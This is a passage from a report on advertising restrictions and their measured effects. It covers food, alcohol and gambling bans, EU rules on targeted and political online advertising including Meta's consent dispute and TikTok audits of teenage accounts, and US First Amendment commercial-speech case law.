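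| Change in weekly calories from restricted foods | Simple comparison with control areas | Researchers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| London | −130 (−0.9%) | −1,001 (−6.7%) |
| Bristol | +88 (+0.5%) | +898 (+6.1%) |

Bristol's increase could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.7 per cent to a rise of 12.9 per cent. Removing adverts is unlikely to make people buy more crisps, so this method can probably be wrong by about 6 per cent in either direction, at least with a sample as small as Bristol's. London's sample was more than four times as large, so its estimate is more reliable, but probably not as reliable as its margin of error implies.

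The two policies also differed in scale. Bristol's council owned about 30 per cent of the city's outdoor advertising space, and only 11 per cent of its bus-stop adverts would have broken the new rules before they took effect. The adverts people saw at bus stops therefore barely changed, so Bristol's results can't show that London's ban failed.

The London estimate also seems surprisingly large. Yau and colleagues note that it implies a cut of 81 grams of sugar per household per week, compared with 30 grams for Britain's levy on sugary drinks. They take this to mean that advertising restrictions could be highly effective. It could equally mean that the estimate is too high, since the levy changed the drinks' recipes and prices, while the ban removed posters but left television and online adverts in place. Thomas, Breeze and colleagues (2022), in *The health, cost and equity impacts of restrictions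 on the advertisement*, calculated the ban's health benefits and savings from the same calorie figure, so any error in it also affects their results.

### Quebec's children and Chile's labels

Since 1980 Quebec has banned commercial advertising aimed at children under 13, for toys as well as food, and the law has survived a court challenge. Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis tested its effect on fast-food consumption in *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children* (2011), using the fact that the law could not stop broadcasts from outside the province. French-speaking children in Quebec mostly watched local channels, which had to obey the law, while English-speaking children there could watch channels from Ontario and the United States.

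To measure the effect of Quebec's advertising ban, Dhar and Baylis compared French-speaking and English-speaking households, with and without children, in Quebec and Ontario. They included Ontario in case French speakers everywhere buy less fast food, and childless households in case something else about Quebec, such as having fewer burger restaurants, reduced purchases. They then looked for an extra reduction found only among French-speaking families with children in Quebec. According to Yau and colleagues, the study found that the ban reduced the likelihood of buying fast food by 13 per cent.

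This design deals with taxes, warnings and trends better than most, because a tax on restaurant meals, for example, would affect every household in the province. Its main weakness is that the spending records began in 1984, four years after the law took effect, so the researchers could not compare spending before and after. French-speaking parents in Quebec might have fed their children differently for reasons unrelated to the law. The result also dates from a time when a provincial government could control most of what a French-speaking child saw on a screen.

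Chile's 2016 law is harder to interpret. It put warning labels on foods high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories, restricted their marketing to children, and removed them from schools. Household purchases of sugary drinks were then 24 per cent lower than the earlier trend predicted, according to Buckland and colleagues. That is a much larger effect than anyone has found for an advertising ban alone, but the labels were introduced at the same time as the marketing restrictions and may have influenced what parents bought. Yau and colleagues report no evidence that reduced exposure to adverts was the cause. Supporters can reasonably call the whole package a success, but the fall in purchases is little evidence of what the advertising rules would have done without the labels.

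### Britain's limits on television and online adverts

A partial ban can fail if advertisers move their adverts to places it doesn't cover. Britain restricted junk-food adverts around children's television programmes in 2007, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, estimated that children saw 34 per cent fewer of them. But advertisers moved to programmes for mixed audiences, which many children also watched. Independent researchers cited by Yau and colleagues concluded that children's total exposure had not changed and that the rest of the population saw more junk-food adverts. Another study attributed a fall in families' purchases of these foods to the rules, but it compared one period with another, so it can't easily rule out other changes in what families bought.

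A stricter UK law, in force since 5 January 2026, bans adverts for less healthy food and drink on television between 5.30 a.m. and 9 p.m., and bans paid adverts for them online at any time. The UK government's *Response to brand advertising exemption from advertising restrictions for less healthy food* (2025) predicts that the restrictions will remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets. The country has about 14 million children, so this is about 500 calories per child per year, or less than two a day.

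The law lets a company advertise its name, or the name of a range, as long as the advert does not depict a specific less healthy product. The government allowed this because it did not want to label whole brands as unhealthy and hoped to encourage them to change their recipes. Obesity Health Alliance (2025), a coalition of health groups, objected that the exemption covers both Cadbury as a company and Cadbury Dairy Milk as a range. The words "Dairy Milk" on a purple background can make people think of the chocolate even without a picture of it.

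The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which handles complaints, has had to decide how far a brand's adverts may hint at its products. The ASA's *Mars Wrigley Confectionery UK Ltd* describes an Instagram advert that Mars paid for in January 2026, which showed two cartoon M&M's, one round and green and the other oval and yellow, but no packets or pictures of sweets. Mars called it brand advertising, but the ASA ruled that the yellow character stood for a particular product, Peanut M&M's, partly because it was the same shape, according to *Less healthy food ads* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. *Mars rebuked again by UK watchdog over HFSS ad rules* (Bhowmik, 2026) reports that the ASA found against Mars again in December. McDonald's took a safer course with a television advert for its delivery service, which ran before 9 p.m. and showed no food or drink, according to Lewis Silkin.

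The rules on advertising less healthy food do not cover some fast food. The ASA rejected complaints about adverts for Domino's pizzas, KFC chicken and a Burger King Whopper because the products did not meet the legal definition of less healthy food, according to IIPLA's *ASA clarifies enforcement of less healthy food advertising rules in recent rulings*. The definition uses a points system from 2004 and 2005. The government finished a stricter version in 2026 but had not put it into force by October, when the Obesity Health Alliance called for the change in an analysis.

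Companies can also still post on their own social media accounts, because the online ban applies only to paid adverts. *Click-bait vs children’s health*, a report by the youth campaign group Bite Back, analysed hundreds of TikTok and Instagram posts by large food chains and found that many used jokes and memes to promote unhealthy products. A general ban on paid advertising would also allow such posts.

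The Food Foundation, a charity, argues that food companies have moved advertising to billboards and bus shelters, which the law does not cover. Its *Regulation failing as report shows food industry finds new ways to advertise* reports that their outdoor spending rose by 28 per cent between 2021 and 2024, after the government had announced the ban. But the pandemic had emptied the streets in 2021, and total outdoor advertising revenue then recovered from £901 million to £1,395 million, a rise of 55 per cent, according to Outsmart's *UK Out of Home Revenue 2024 Q4* (2025). Food companies' outdoor spending therefore grew more slowly than the market as a whole. McDonald's outdoor spending rose by 71 per cent, which supports the charity's argument better. The ban had not started by 2024, so a comparison that includes 2026 would be a fairer test.

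The early results are about the adverts, not what children eat. System1, which tests adverts on viewers, found that its predictor of short-term sales had fallen by 8.3 per cent since 2025 in the affected food categories, while its measure of long-term brand-building was broadly unchanged, according to Advanced Television's *HFSS restrictions hit short-term sales potential* (2026). Brand recognition fell in two of these categories, convenience and bakery. Business Quarter's *Advertising restrictions reshape British Christmas campaigns* (2026) reports that Christmas adverts in 2026 showed far fewer identifiable less healthy products and more celebrities. Its *Advertising restrictions reshape supermarket festive campaigns* (2026) reports that supermarkets' Christmas adverts produced weaker food-related emotions in tests, and that viewers were less likely to recognise the brand.

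These findings suggest that the law has made adverts less appetising and, in some cases, made it harder for viewers to tell which brand they are for. Researchers will find it difficult to measure whether children eat less as a result. The restrictions cover the whole country, so there is no British region to compare against, and many advertisers began complying voluntarily in October 2025, so there is no clear starting date. A change of two calories a day would be far too small for a study like London's to detect.

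### Alcohol

Total sales are a less useful measure for alcohol than for tobacco. *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* (Saffer, 2003) reports that about nine in ten American adults use alcohol in limited amounts without harm, and the rest abuse it. A ban could reduce total sales because moderate drinkers drink a little less, without helping alcoholics. It could also help a few heavy drinkers without visibly changing the total.

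France's Loi Evin, passed in 1991, bans alcohol adverts on television and in cinemas, and bans alcohol companies from sponsoring sport. Other alcohol adverts may state facts such as a drink's strength, origin and ingredients, but may not show attractive people enjoying it. This restriction is an attempt to write the informative view of advertising into law. French people have drunk less since the law passed, but they had been drinking less every decade since the 1960s, mainly because they were giving up everyday table wine. A simple comparison of drinking before and after 1991 therefore can't show whether the law reduced it.

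A 2014 Cochrane review, one of a series that assesses medical and public-health evidence to strict standards, looked for better tests of alcohol advertising bans and found four usable studies. Three tracked beer, wine or spirits sales when Canadian provinces introduced or lifted bans in the 1970s and 1980s. Combined, they showed a small rise in beer drinking after a ban, which could easily have been due to chance. The fourth was an experiment in which 80 young Dutch men watched a film with commercial breaks and could help themselves to drinks. Those who saw alcohol commercials drank about 0.7 of a drink more than those who saw neutral ones.

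Only the Dutch experiment assigned adverts at random, so only it can clearly separate their effect from other influences. But it measured drinking on a single evening, with a fridge full of beer nearby. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend either for or against a ban.

Sponsors have found ways around the French law. When France hosted football's European Championship in 2016, Carlsberg could not put its name beside the pitch. Instead, it bought boards that read "Probably" in its usual lettering and colours, a reference to its slogan about being probably the best lager in the world. Viewers had to know Carlsberg already to recognise the boards as beer adverts, so this kind of evasion works much better for a famous brand than for a new one.

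### Gambling

Italy banned nearly all gambling advertising in July 2018 and gambling sponsorship in 2019. The law exempted some national lotteries but covered television, the internet and football shirts, so it was closer to a comprehensive ban than most countries' rules for alcohol or food.

Betting companies responded by promoting sports-news websites with almost the same names as their betting sites. In 2024, for example, Inter Milan agreed to put "Betsson.sport", a football-news website that shares its name with the betting company Betsson, on its shirts. The club could say it was advertising journalism, but the payment makes little sense unless fans also think of the bookmaker. To close this gap, a law would have to ban adverts for anything that shares a gambling company's name, as some tobacco laws do for clothes and lighters with cigarette branding.

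Italians staked about €107 billion in 2018 and nearly €150 billion in 2023. These totals include winnings that people bet again, so they are much larger than gamblers' losses. Gambling grew despite the advertising ban, but it might have grown faster without it. Online betting was spreading across Europe, and the pandemic closed Italy's betting shops for months, which pushed customers to bet on their phones. Betting companies' records would allow a better test of whether Italians opened fewer accounts or lost less after 2018 than the same companies' customers in a country without a ban.

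## What happened when laws restricted targeted and political advertising online?

Italy's ban stopped betting companies from advertising to almost anyone. Targeting rules let companies advertise but limit how they, or the platforms carrying their adverts, choose who sees them. The European Union has gone further with such rules than the United States. It has banned platforms from using profiles to choose adverts for children, pressed Meta into offering less personalised adverts, and regulated political adverts so strictly that Google and Meta stopped selling them in the EU. There is good evidence on how companies responded, but much less on whether users are better off.

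### How a targeted advert reaches someone

To show a bakery's advert to a particular woman, Instagram first collects data on what she watches, likes and searches for, and on what she buys from other websites and apps that share their records with Meta. Software uses this data to build a profile, which might predict that she likes baking and lives near the bakery. Each time the app has room for an advert, it runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach her. It then shows her the winning advert and records whether she responds, which improves its next prediction.

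The auction relies on the profile to estimate how likely a person is to respond to each advert. Suppose a bakery offers £5 for each new customer and a gym offers £20 for each new member, and both pay only when they get one. The platform multiplies each offer by the chance that the person will respond, and shows the advert it expects to earn more from.

| Person who will see the advert | Bakery's advert | Gym's advert | Winner |
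|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who watches baking videos | £5 × 1% = 5p | £20 × 0.1% = 2p | Bakery |
| Man who has been looking at gyms | £5 × 0.1% = 0.5p | £20 × 1% = 20p | Gym |
| Either of them, without a profile | £5 × 0.55% = 2.75p | £20 × 0.55% = 11p | Gym |

With profiles, the platform expects to earn 25p from these two people. Without profiles, it knows only the average response, so the gym wins both auctions and the platform expects to earn 22p. That is only 3p less, but neither person sees the bakery's ad. Real auctions are more complicated, and the bakery could still advertise without profiles beside baking videos, whose viewers are likely to be interested.

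Neither business picked out the woman or the man. A law that only stopped advertisers from choosing their audience would change little, because the platform would still use its predictions to decide who sees each ad. Four EU laws affect different steps of this process.

| EU law | Steps it mainly affects | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Collection and profiling | A legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data |
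| Digital Markets Act | Collection and profiling | Consent before the largest platforms combine data from different services |
| Digital Services Act | Delivery | Labels, and limits on using profiles to choose adverts |
| Political advertising regulation | Profiling and delivery | Separate consent for political targeting, and labels that name the sponsor |

### The Digital Services Act's two bans

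Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act bans platforms from targeting ads using sensitive data, including ethnicity, political opinions, sexual orientation, health and religion. The ban protects both adults and children, and it applies even when users consent.

Article 28(2) bans profile-based adverts only when the platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The Act does not require platforms to collect extra data to check a user's age, so a fifteen-year-old who gave a false date of birth may still see targeted adverts. Platforms can also show minors adverts that match the video they are watching.

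It is hard to check whether platforms obey. The Act requires the largest ones to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which came out in late 2024, and found that the auditors had used inconsistent methods with little technical depth. The audit firms had borrowed their approach from financial auditing, in which they inspect documents, interview managers and watch procedures. That approach works for a stable ledger but is poorly suited to a system that chooses adverts, because the system keeps changing as people use it.

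A platform's own explanations can also mislead an auditor. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. They recommend that auditors pose as users and record what the platform shows them.

### What teenage accounts saw on TikTok

Members of the same research group tried this on TikTok in December 2025. For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) set up pairs of automated accounts in Germany. The accounts in each pair had the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming), but one had a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because their software could not classify its videos reliably.

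Each account searched for its topic for a day and liked the videos it found. For the next ten days, it used TikTok's main feed for an hour a day, watching and liking videos on its topic and skipping the rest. An AI model then looked for three kinds of commercial video: adverts sold by TikTok, promotion labelled by the creator, and unlabelled promotion, which the model identified from signs such as discount codes. Two researchers checked 113 of the videos by hand, and each agreed with the model's classification about nine times in ten.

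The accounts saw 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were commercial. The table adds up the results for the three accounts in each age group.

| | Aged 16–17 | Aged 20–21 |
|---|---|---|
| All videos seen | 2,395 | 4,700 |
| Adverts sold by TikTok | 28 | 515 |
| Of these, matching the account's interest | 4 (14%) | 109 (21%) |
| Other promotion, labelled or not | 237 | 566 |
| Of this, matching the account's interest | 217 (92%) | 450 (80%) |

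TikTok showed the teenage accounts very few of the adverts it had sold, but other promotion made up 10 per cent of the videos they were shown, compared with 12 per cent for the adult accounts. Creators had labelled only 14 of the 237 promotional videos shown to the teenage accounts. More than half of the 237 went to the account focused on beauty.

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with Article 28(2), but they base this on only 28 adverts. Three of the seven adverts shown to the teenage gaming account were about games, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other teenage accounts. This suggests profiling, although seven adverts are too few to be sure.

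The Act allows the rest, because when a make-up brand pays a creator, TikTok is not paid to promote the video. The researchers looked at about 50 videos by 15 influencers popular with teenagers. Some influencers had used a hashtag or a discount code instead of TikTok's label, and others had chosen the wrong label. TikTok had not visibly corrected them, and the Act does not require it to.

Of the promotion shown to the teenage beauty account outside TikTok's advertising system, 92 per cent was about beauty, compared with 6 per cent for the other two teenage accounts. The researchers call this gap a profiling effect, and report that such effects were five to eight times as large for teenagers as in the adverts adults saw through TikTok's advertising system. This comparison exaggerates the difference in targeting. An account that likes only beauty videos will get a feed full of them, and many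 of the people who make them sell make-up, while most of what TikTok's advertisers sell has nothing to do with beauty, fitness or games. To find out whether TikTok targets promotion more closely than ordinary videos, researchers would have to compare the two within the same feed. But a sixteen-year-old girl still sees these sales pitches because of what TikTok has learned about her, which Article 28(2) was meant to prevent.

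Solarova and colleagues want EU law to define advertising by its commercial purpose and to require platforms to find and label undeclared promotion. A definition based on payment to anyone would close only part of the gap, because it would leave out the make-up brand's posts on its own account. The audit counts such posts together with paid deals, so it can't show how much promotion each definition would cover.

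It also can't show that the Act pushed advertisers towards influencers. Adult accounts saw slightly more of this promotion than teenage ones, even though advertisers are allowed to target adults directly, so much of it would probably exist without the ban. But advertisers can still legally reach teenagers by interest through influencers.

A clear definition does not guarantee enforcement, either. The Act plainly covers the adverts Meta sells, and Meta has a contract with each buyer. But on 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of views in the EU. Some of the adverts used AI-generated images of public figures who had supposedly made money from an investment. The Commission thinks Meta should do more to check who its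 advertisers are. Meta can still respond, and could be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover if the finding is confirmed.

### Meta and behavioural advertising

Behavioural advertising selects the adverts people see using records of what they do. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to use personal data this way. Consent is one ground, but Meta first relied on two others. It argued that it needed the data to perform its contract with users, and later that it had a legitimate interest in using it.

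Ireland's data protection authority supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. In December 2022 it ordered Meta to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for behavioural advertising. Meta switched to legitimate interests the following April. Norway's authority thought this was still illegal, and in July 2023 it temporarily banned Meta from showing Norwegians behavioural advertising without their consent. When Meta did not comply, the authority fined it one million kroner a day.

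A national authority can take only temporary measures of this kind, so Norway asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, to act. On 27 October 2023 the Board told the Irish authority to extend the ban to the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The order forbade Meta to use either of its two legal grounds for behavioural advertising, but did not forbid such advertising with users' consent.

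Meta responded in November 2023 by making people choose between consenting to personalised adverts and paying for a version without adverts, at first €9.99 a month on the web. According to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025), the Act requires Meta to offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who won't let it combine their data. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for not offering one. That was about half a day's revenue for Meta, based on the Euronews (2026) figure of about €150 billion for 2024. Meta has challenged the fine in court, arguing among other things that the Commission misjudged the ad-free option, according to MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025).

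In November 2024 Meta added an option to see less personalised adverts, but users reached it only after choosing between paying and seeing adverts. Meta told them on the next screen that they were "all set", so many probably never reached the second choice. In December 2025 Meta promised a clearer choice from the following month. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) called this the first time Meta's social networks had offered such a choice. The Commission said it would collect evidence on how many people used the new option after its introduction.

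The European consumer federation BEUC thinks the new version is still illegal. In *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), it acknowledges that Meta has removed the "all set" screen, but objects that people still have to decide whether to pay before they see the less personalised option. Those who saw personalised adverts before will probably find personalised adverts already selected. Anyone who switches gets ad breaks that interrupt their browsing. BEUC argues, correctly, that having less data doesn't force Meta to add these breaks, but it does make each advert less valuable, and the breaks may be Meta's way of earning the money back. The legal question is whether a service with interruptions is equivalent to one without them, and it is hard to see how it could be.

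The new choice does not seem to have hurt Meta much so far. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) warned investors that further changes could significantly reduce its European revenue. By July 2026, Meta (2026) no longer mentioned this risk in its outlook and reported that worldwide advertising revenue had risen 27 per cent in a year. The worldwide figure could hide a fall in Europe, but Meta would probably have warned investors about a severe one.

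On 9 December 2026, more than three years after the Board's order, the General Court of the European Union ruled that the order was lawful. Its press release, *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), explains why both of Meta's grounds failed. Meta could run Facebook and Instagram without personalised adverts, so it did not need them to perform its contract. It had not shown that it lacked a less intrusive way to pursue its interests, and users could not reasonably have expected it to use their data this way without asking. The court also confirmed that the Board may turn one country's temporary measure into a permanent ban across the area. Meta has a little over two months to appeal, on points of law only.

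The judgment makes it easier for one determined regulator to stop a practice everywhere in the area. But it upholds a ban on relying on two legal arguments that Meta had already replaced with a third. Since 2023, most of the dispute has been about the design of a consent screen, and behavioural advertising has continued throughout.

### The American proposal to ban targeting itself

To avoid arguments about consent, US Representatives Anna Eshoo and Jan Schakowsky and Senator Cory Booker introduced the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act in January 2022. It would have banned platforms from using personal data to target adverts, except by broad location such as a town. Platforms could still have matched adverts to what someone was reading or watching, such as by showing a bakery's advert beside a sourdough recipe.

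The bill died in committee, and so did a second version in 2023. Some states have since passed narrower laws, such as Maryland's ban on targeted advertising to people whom a company knows, or should know, to be under 18. No country has tried a ban as broad as the one Eshoo and her colleagues proposed, so its effects on prices, small firms and free services are untested. The nearest evidence comes from Apple's tracking change, which removed some of the data used to target ads but left platforms free to use their own.

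### Why Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts

The EU's regulation on political advertising took full effect on 10 October 2025. Each political advert must carry a label showing its sponsor, the election or issue it concerns, the amount paid and how the platform targeted it, according to Digital Watch's *Meta to pull all political ads in EU*. A platform may use someone's data to target these adverts only if that person has given "explicit and separate consent" to political advertising (quoted in Jon Loomer's *Meta Bans Political Ads in the European Union*), so agreeing to personalised adverts in general isn't enough.

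The regulation defines political advertising much more broadly than the Digital Services Act defines an advert. It covers messages from parties and candidates, and messages from anyone else that are likely and designed to influence an election, a vote or the making of a law. A charity that pays to promote a post about a clean air bill may therefore be a political advertiser.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU before the regulation applied. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, it objected that the regulation's definition of political advertising could cover an extremely wide range of issues, that no reliable data exists on every local election in 27 countries, and that officials might not finish the technical guidance until a few months before the deadline. Meta called the requirements unworkable in *Ending Political,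 Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) and stopped selling such adverts on 6 October 2025.

The companies had an interest in blaming the law, but their decision makes commercial sense even if the rules were workable. Suppose a platform makes €20 million a year from political adverts in the EU. Checking them would cost €12 million a year, and the platform estimates a 1 per cent chance each year of a €1 billion fine for missing some. The expected fine is €10 million a year, so the platform would lose €2 million a year by continuing to run the adverts. Google had made a similar calculation elsewhere. It restricted political adverts in Brazil, Canada and France after those countries introduced new rules, according to Android Central's *Google to stop showing political ads, paid YouTube promotions in the EU* (2024).

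Meta has stayed in Europe despite a longer and more expensive dispute over behavioural advertising. It had far more to lose by leaving, since advertising brings in 98 per cent of its revenue. A company is more likely to withdraw when a rule affects a small part of its business, so a law meant only to require disclosure may end up working as a ban.

The two EU laws also show why it is difficult to define advertising. The Digital Services Act counts only what a platform is paid to show. Platforms can apply this definition easily because they know who has paid them, but it leaves out influencers whom advertisers pay directly. The political advertising regulation uses a broader definition that covers much more, but it requires platforms to judge what each message is for, and two of the largest stopped accepting political ads in the EU rather than try to do this.

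### Who lost reach in political debate

Parties, candidates and charities can still post about politics for free, but a new party or a small charity has lost a way to reach people who have never heard of it. A group of civil society organisations warned in a joint statement, Liberties' *Google's Political Advertising Ban in Europe Will Restrict Political Discourse Online*, that Google's decision would restrict people's access to diverse political views. Simon, in *Why Should We Worry About Google's Decision to Stop Serving Political Advertising*, expected campaign groups to suffer in particular, because so many of their adverts count as political. Google left an exception for official communications, according to the trade publication PPC Land's *Google restricts EU political ads to official communications only*, so some public bodies may still be able to buy adverts when their critics can't.

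These are reasonable predictions, but they come from groups that wanted to keep advertising, and they don't measure anyone's reach. Losing adverts also hurts a small party less if its larger rivals had been outspending it. Campaigns might instead pay influencers to praise a candidate. The regulation covers such payments, but a campaign that hides them avoids both the label and the platforms' bans. TikTok's record with make-up brands suggests platforms would often miss hidden payments.

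Researchers could test the predictions by comparing how many people saw posts by small parties, large parties and charities before and after October 2025. Britain would be a useful comparison, because the EU's regulation does not apply there. The researchers would need to count paid views from before the change as well as free ones, because a charity that reached most of its audience through ads may have lost that audience even if its free posts reach as many people as ever.

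## Would free-speech law in the United States allow a ban?

Congress never passed the bill to ban targeted adverts, so no court has had to decide whether it was constitutional. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and courts apply the same rule to states and cities. Until the 1970s, the amendment gave adverts almost no protection. Today courts would almost certainly strike down a total ban on paid advertising, and probably a ban on chatbots promoting products to adults for payment. Rules that cover only advertising to children or hidden sponsorship are more likely to survive.

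### From a submarine to the price of medicine

In 1940 a man named Chrestensen moored a former Navy submarine in New York and printed handbills inviting people to pay to see it. The police told him that the city banned commercial leaflets in the streets but allowed leaflets of information or protest. He removed the admission fee from the handbill and printed a protest on the back against the city's refusal to let him use a pier, but the police still stopped him.

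In *Valentine v. Chrestensen* (1942), the Supreme Court sided with the police, holding that the Constitution did not stop governments from restricting "purely commercial advertising" in the streets (the opinion is reproduced in Open Casebook's *Commercial Speech doctrine*). The Court thought Chrestensen had added the protest only to get round the ban, and that any merchant could do the same. It gave almost no reason for leaving adverts unprotected. Justice William Douglas, who had joined the unanimous ruling, later called the decision "casual, almost offhand".

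The U.S. Supreme Court changed its position in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976). Virginia treated it as unprofessional conduct for a pharmacist to advertise the price of a prescription drug. Customers, rather than pharmacists, challenged the rule: a woman who needed medicine every day and two organisations with many members who bought it. Prices varied widely, and the Court noted that 40 tablets of one antibiotic cost between $2.59 and $6.00 within the city of Richmond.

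Virginia argued that price competition would drive careful pharmacists out of business. The Court answered that the state could set whatever professional standards it liked, but could not protect pharmacists by keeping their customers ignorant of lawful prices. It reasoned that the advertising ban did not stop careless pharmacists from cutting corners and only shielded them from cheaper rivals. The Court also said that if pharmacists had a right to advertise, customers had a right to receive the adverts.

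The Court also treated as settled that speech does not lose its protection because somebody paid to spread it. One of the cases it cited, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), concerned a full-page advert that civil rights campaigners had bought. A ban on all paid advertising would cover that advert and every political commercial. Courts allow restrictions on political speech only when the government has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to act on it, and few laws meet that standard. Courts would almost certainly strike down Simone's total ban for its treatment of political adverts alone.

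A legislature could avoid this by banning only adverts for products. The Supreme Court gives these adverts less protection than political speech because they are commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes a commercial transaction.

### The Central Hudson test

The Court explained how much less in a case about electricity. In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity companies to stop promoting the use of electricity. The shortage eased, but the Commission kept the ban to save energy, and a company called Central Hudson sued. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Court asked four questions:

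1. Is the advert for something legal, and is it free of misleading claims? If not, the government may ban it.
2. Does the government have a substantial reason for the restriction?
3. Does the restriction directly serve that reason?
4. Does it restrict no more speech than it needs to?

The advertising ban passed the first three steps but failed the fourth, because it stopped the company from advertising devices that might save energy, such as heat pumps. The Commission also had not shown that a milder rule, such as requiring adverts to state how efficient a device was, would fail.

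Justice William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, pointed out that the Commission had considered heat pumps and concluded that they would probably increase consumption, because they come with air conditioning. He also warned that an ingenious lawyer can always think of a milder rule than the one a state chose. The Court partly addressed this concern in 1989 by saying that the fit between a restriction and its purpose need only be reasonable, not perfect.

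At the third step, the Court relied on little more than common sense. It reasoned that Central Hudson would not have fought the ban unless it expected adverts to raise its sales. It also assumed that a firm's willingness to pay for adverts shows that customers are interested in them. Later research gives reason to doubt both inferences. For example, eBay paid for search adverts that lost it money. The Court has since asked governments for better evidence that a restriction will work.

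### Liquor, tobacco and doctors' prescriptions

For a while the test allowed some bans on advertising particular products. In 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court let Puerto Rico ban casino adverts aimed at its own residents, even though they could legally gamble. In 1993 it upheld federal limits on broadcasting lottery adverts, which supported the policy of states without lotteries and let states with lotteries promote theirs.

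The Court became much stricter about advertising bans in *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island* (1996), which ended Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices. The state said the ban discouraged drinking by keeping prices high, though prices barely moved after it ended. All nine justices voted to strike it down, but for different reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the main opinion that blanket bans on truthful price adverts need "special care" and rarely survive, according to a summary by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Rhode Island could have discouraged drinking by other means, such as a higher tax.

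Stevens also rejected a "vice exception" for legal products that a government disapproves of, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advertisers' Free-Speech Rights Bolstered*. The special powers over alcohol that the Twenty-first Amendment gives states did not help the state either, because the U.S. Supreme Court (1996) held that states must still respect the First Amendment when they use them. Justice Clarence Thomas (1996), in *Liquormart, Inc. v. Rhode Island*, went further, arguing that keeping buyers ignorant to steer their choices is never a legitimate aim, so a court should not even weigh it.

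In *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001), the Court considered a Massachusetts ban meant to protect children, which covered outdoor tobacco adverts within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. It ruled that federal law already barred states from making such a rule for cigarettes. For cigars and smokeless tobacco, it applied the four steps. It accepted the state's evidence linking adverts to under-age use, but struck down the ban because the zones covered about nine tenths of the state's three largest cities, so adults there would have seen hardly any outdoor adverts for a product they could legally buy. The Court did let Massachusetts require shops to keep tobacco out of customers' reach, because that rule controlled how shops sold the product, not what they said about it.

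*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is the case closest to today's arguments about persuasive technology. American pharmacies sell records of which drugs each doctor prescribes. Data companies turn these into reports for drug manufacturers, whose sales representatives use them to tailor their pitch to each doctor. Vermont thought this led doctors to choose expensive brand-name drugs, so it banned using the records for marketing unless the doctor consented. Researchers, insurers and others could still use them.

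The Court struck the law down 6 to 3. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Vermont had singled out one kind of message, marketing, and one kind of speaker, drug companies. The state could answer the sales pitches with its own campaign for cheaper drugs, but finding a message too persuasive did not entitle it to weaken that message.

This makes it harder to justify restricting an advert solely because the technology behind it works well. It also suggests that the failed bill on targeted adverts was vulnerable, because it restricted the use of personal data for advertising but not for other purposes. Kennedy indicated that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had prohibited the sale and disclosure of the records with only a few narrow exceptions. A general privacy law might therefore survive where a law aimed at advertising would not, even though it would restrict more uses of the data.

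The 1971 ban on cigarette commercials is still in force. Broadcasters challenged it at the time and lost, and the Supreme Court's later decision in *Virginia Pharmacy* left open the special problems of broadcasting. The precedent would do little to support a ban on chatbot companies' adverts, because these companies, unlike broadcasters, do not use scarce public frequencies under government licences.

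### Why billboard bans have often survived

In *Metromedia v. San Diego* (1981), the Court considered a city law that banned most billboards but let businesses advertise on their own premises. Most of the justices accepted the restriction on commercial billboards because they thought road safety and the city's appearance were substantial reasons for it, and they trusted the council's judgment that billboards harmed both. The Court still struck down the law, because it let a shop advertise its bread but not put up a sign about an election, and because it exempted some political and social messages but not others. Cities could fix these faults by redrafting, and many billboard bans have survived since.

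Austin, Texas, barred owners from converting billboards into digital screens if the billboards advertised something located elsewhere, such as a bakery across town. Billboard companies argued that the rule depended on a sign's content, because an inspector had to read the sign to know whether it advertised the building it stood on. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court disagreed 6 to 3, as FIRE's *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* reports. The rule treated every subject alike and depended only on where the sign stood relative to what it advertised.

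Courts are more lenient towards rules about the time, place or manner of speech. Such a rule must have a purpose unrelated to the content of the speech, serve a significant public interest, and leave people other good ways to communicate. For example, a city might ban billboards because they block the view, which they do whatever they advertise and whether or not anyone believes them. The city can't restore the view without removing the billboards, and businesses can still advertise in newspapers. A ban on advertising a product, by contrast, usually aims to stop ads from persuading people to buy it.

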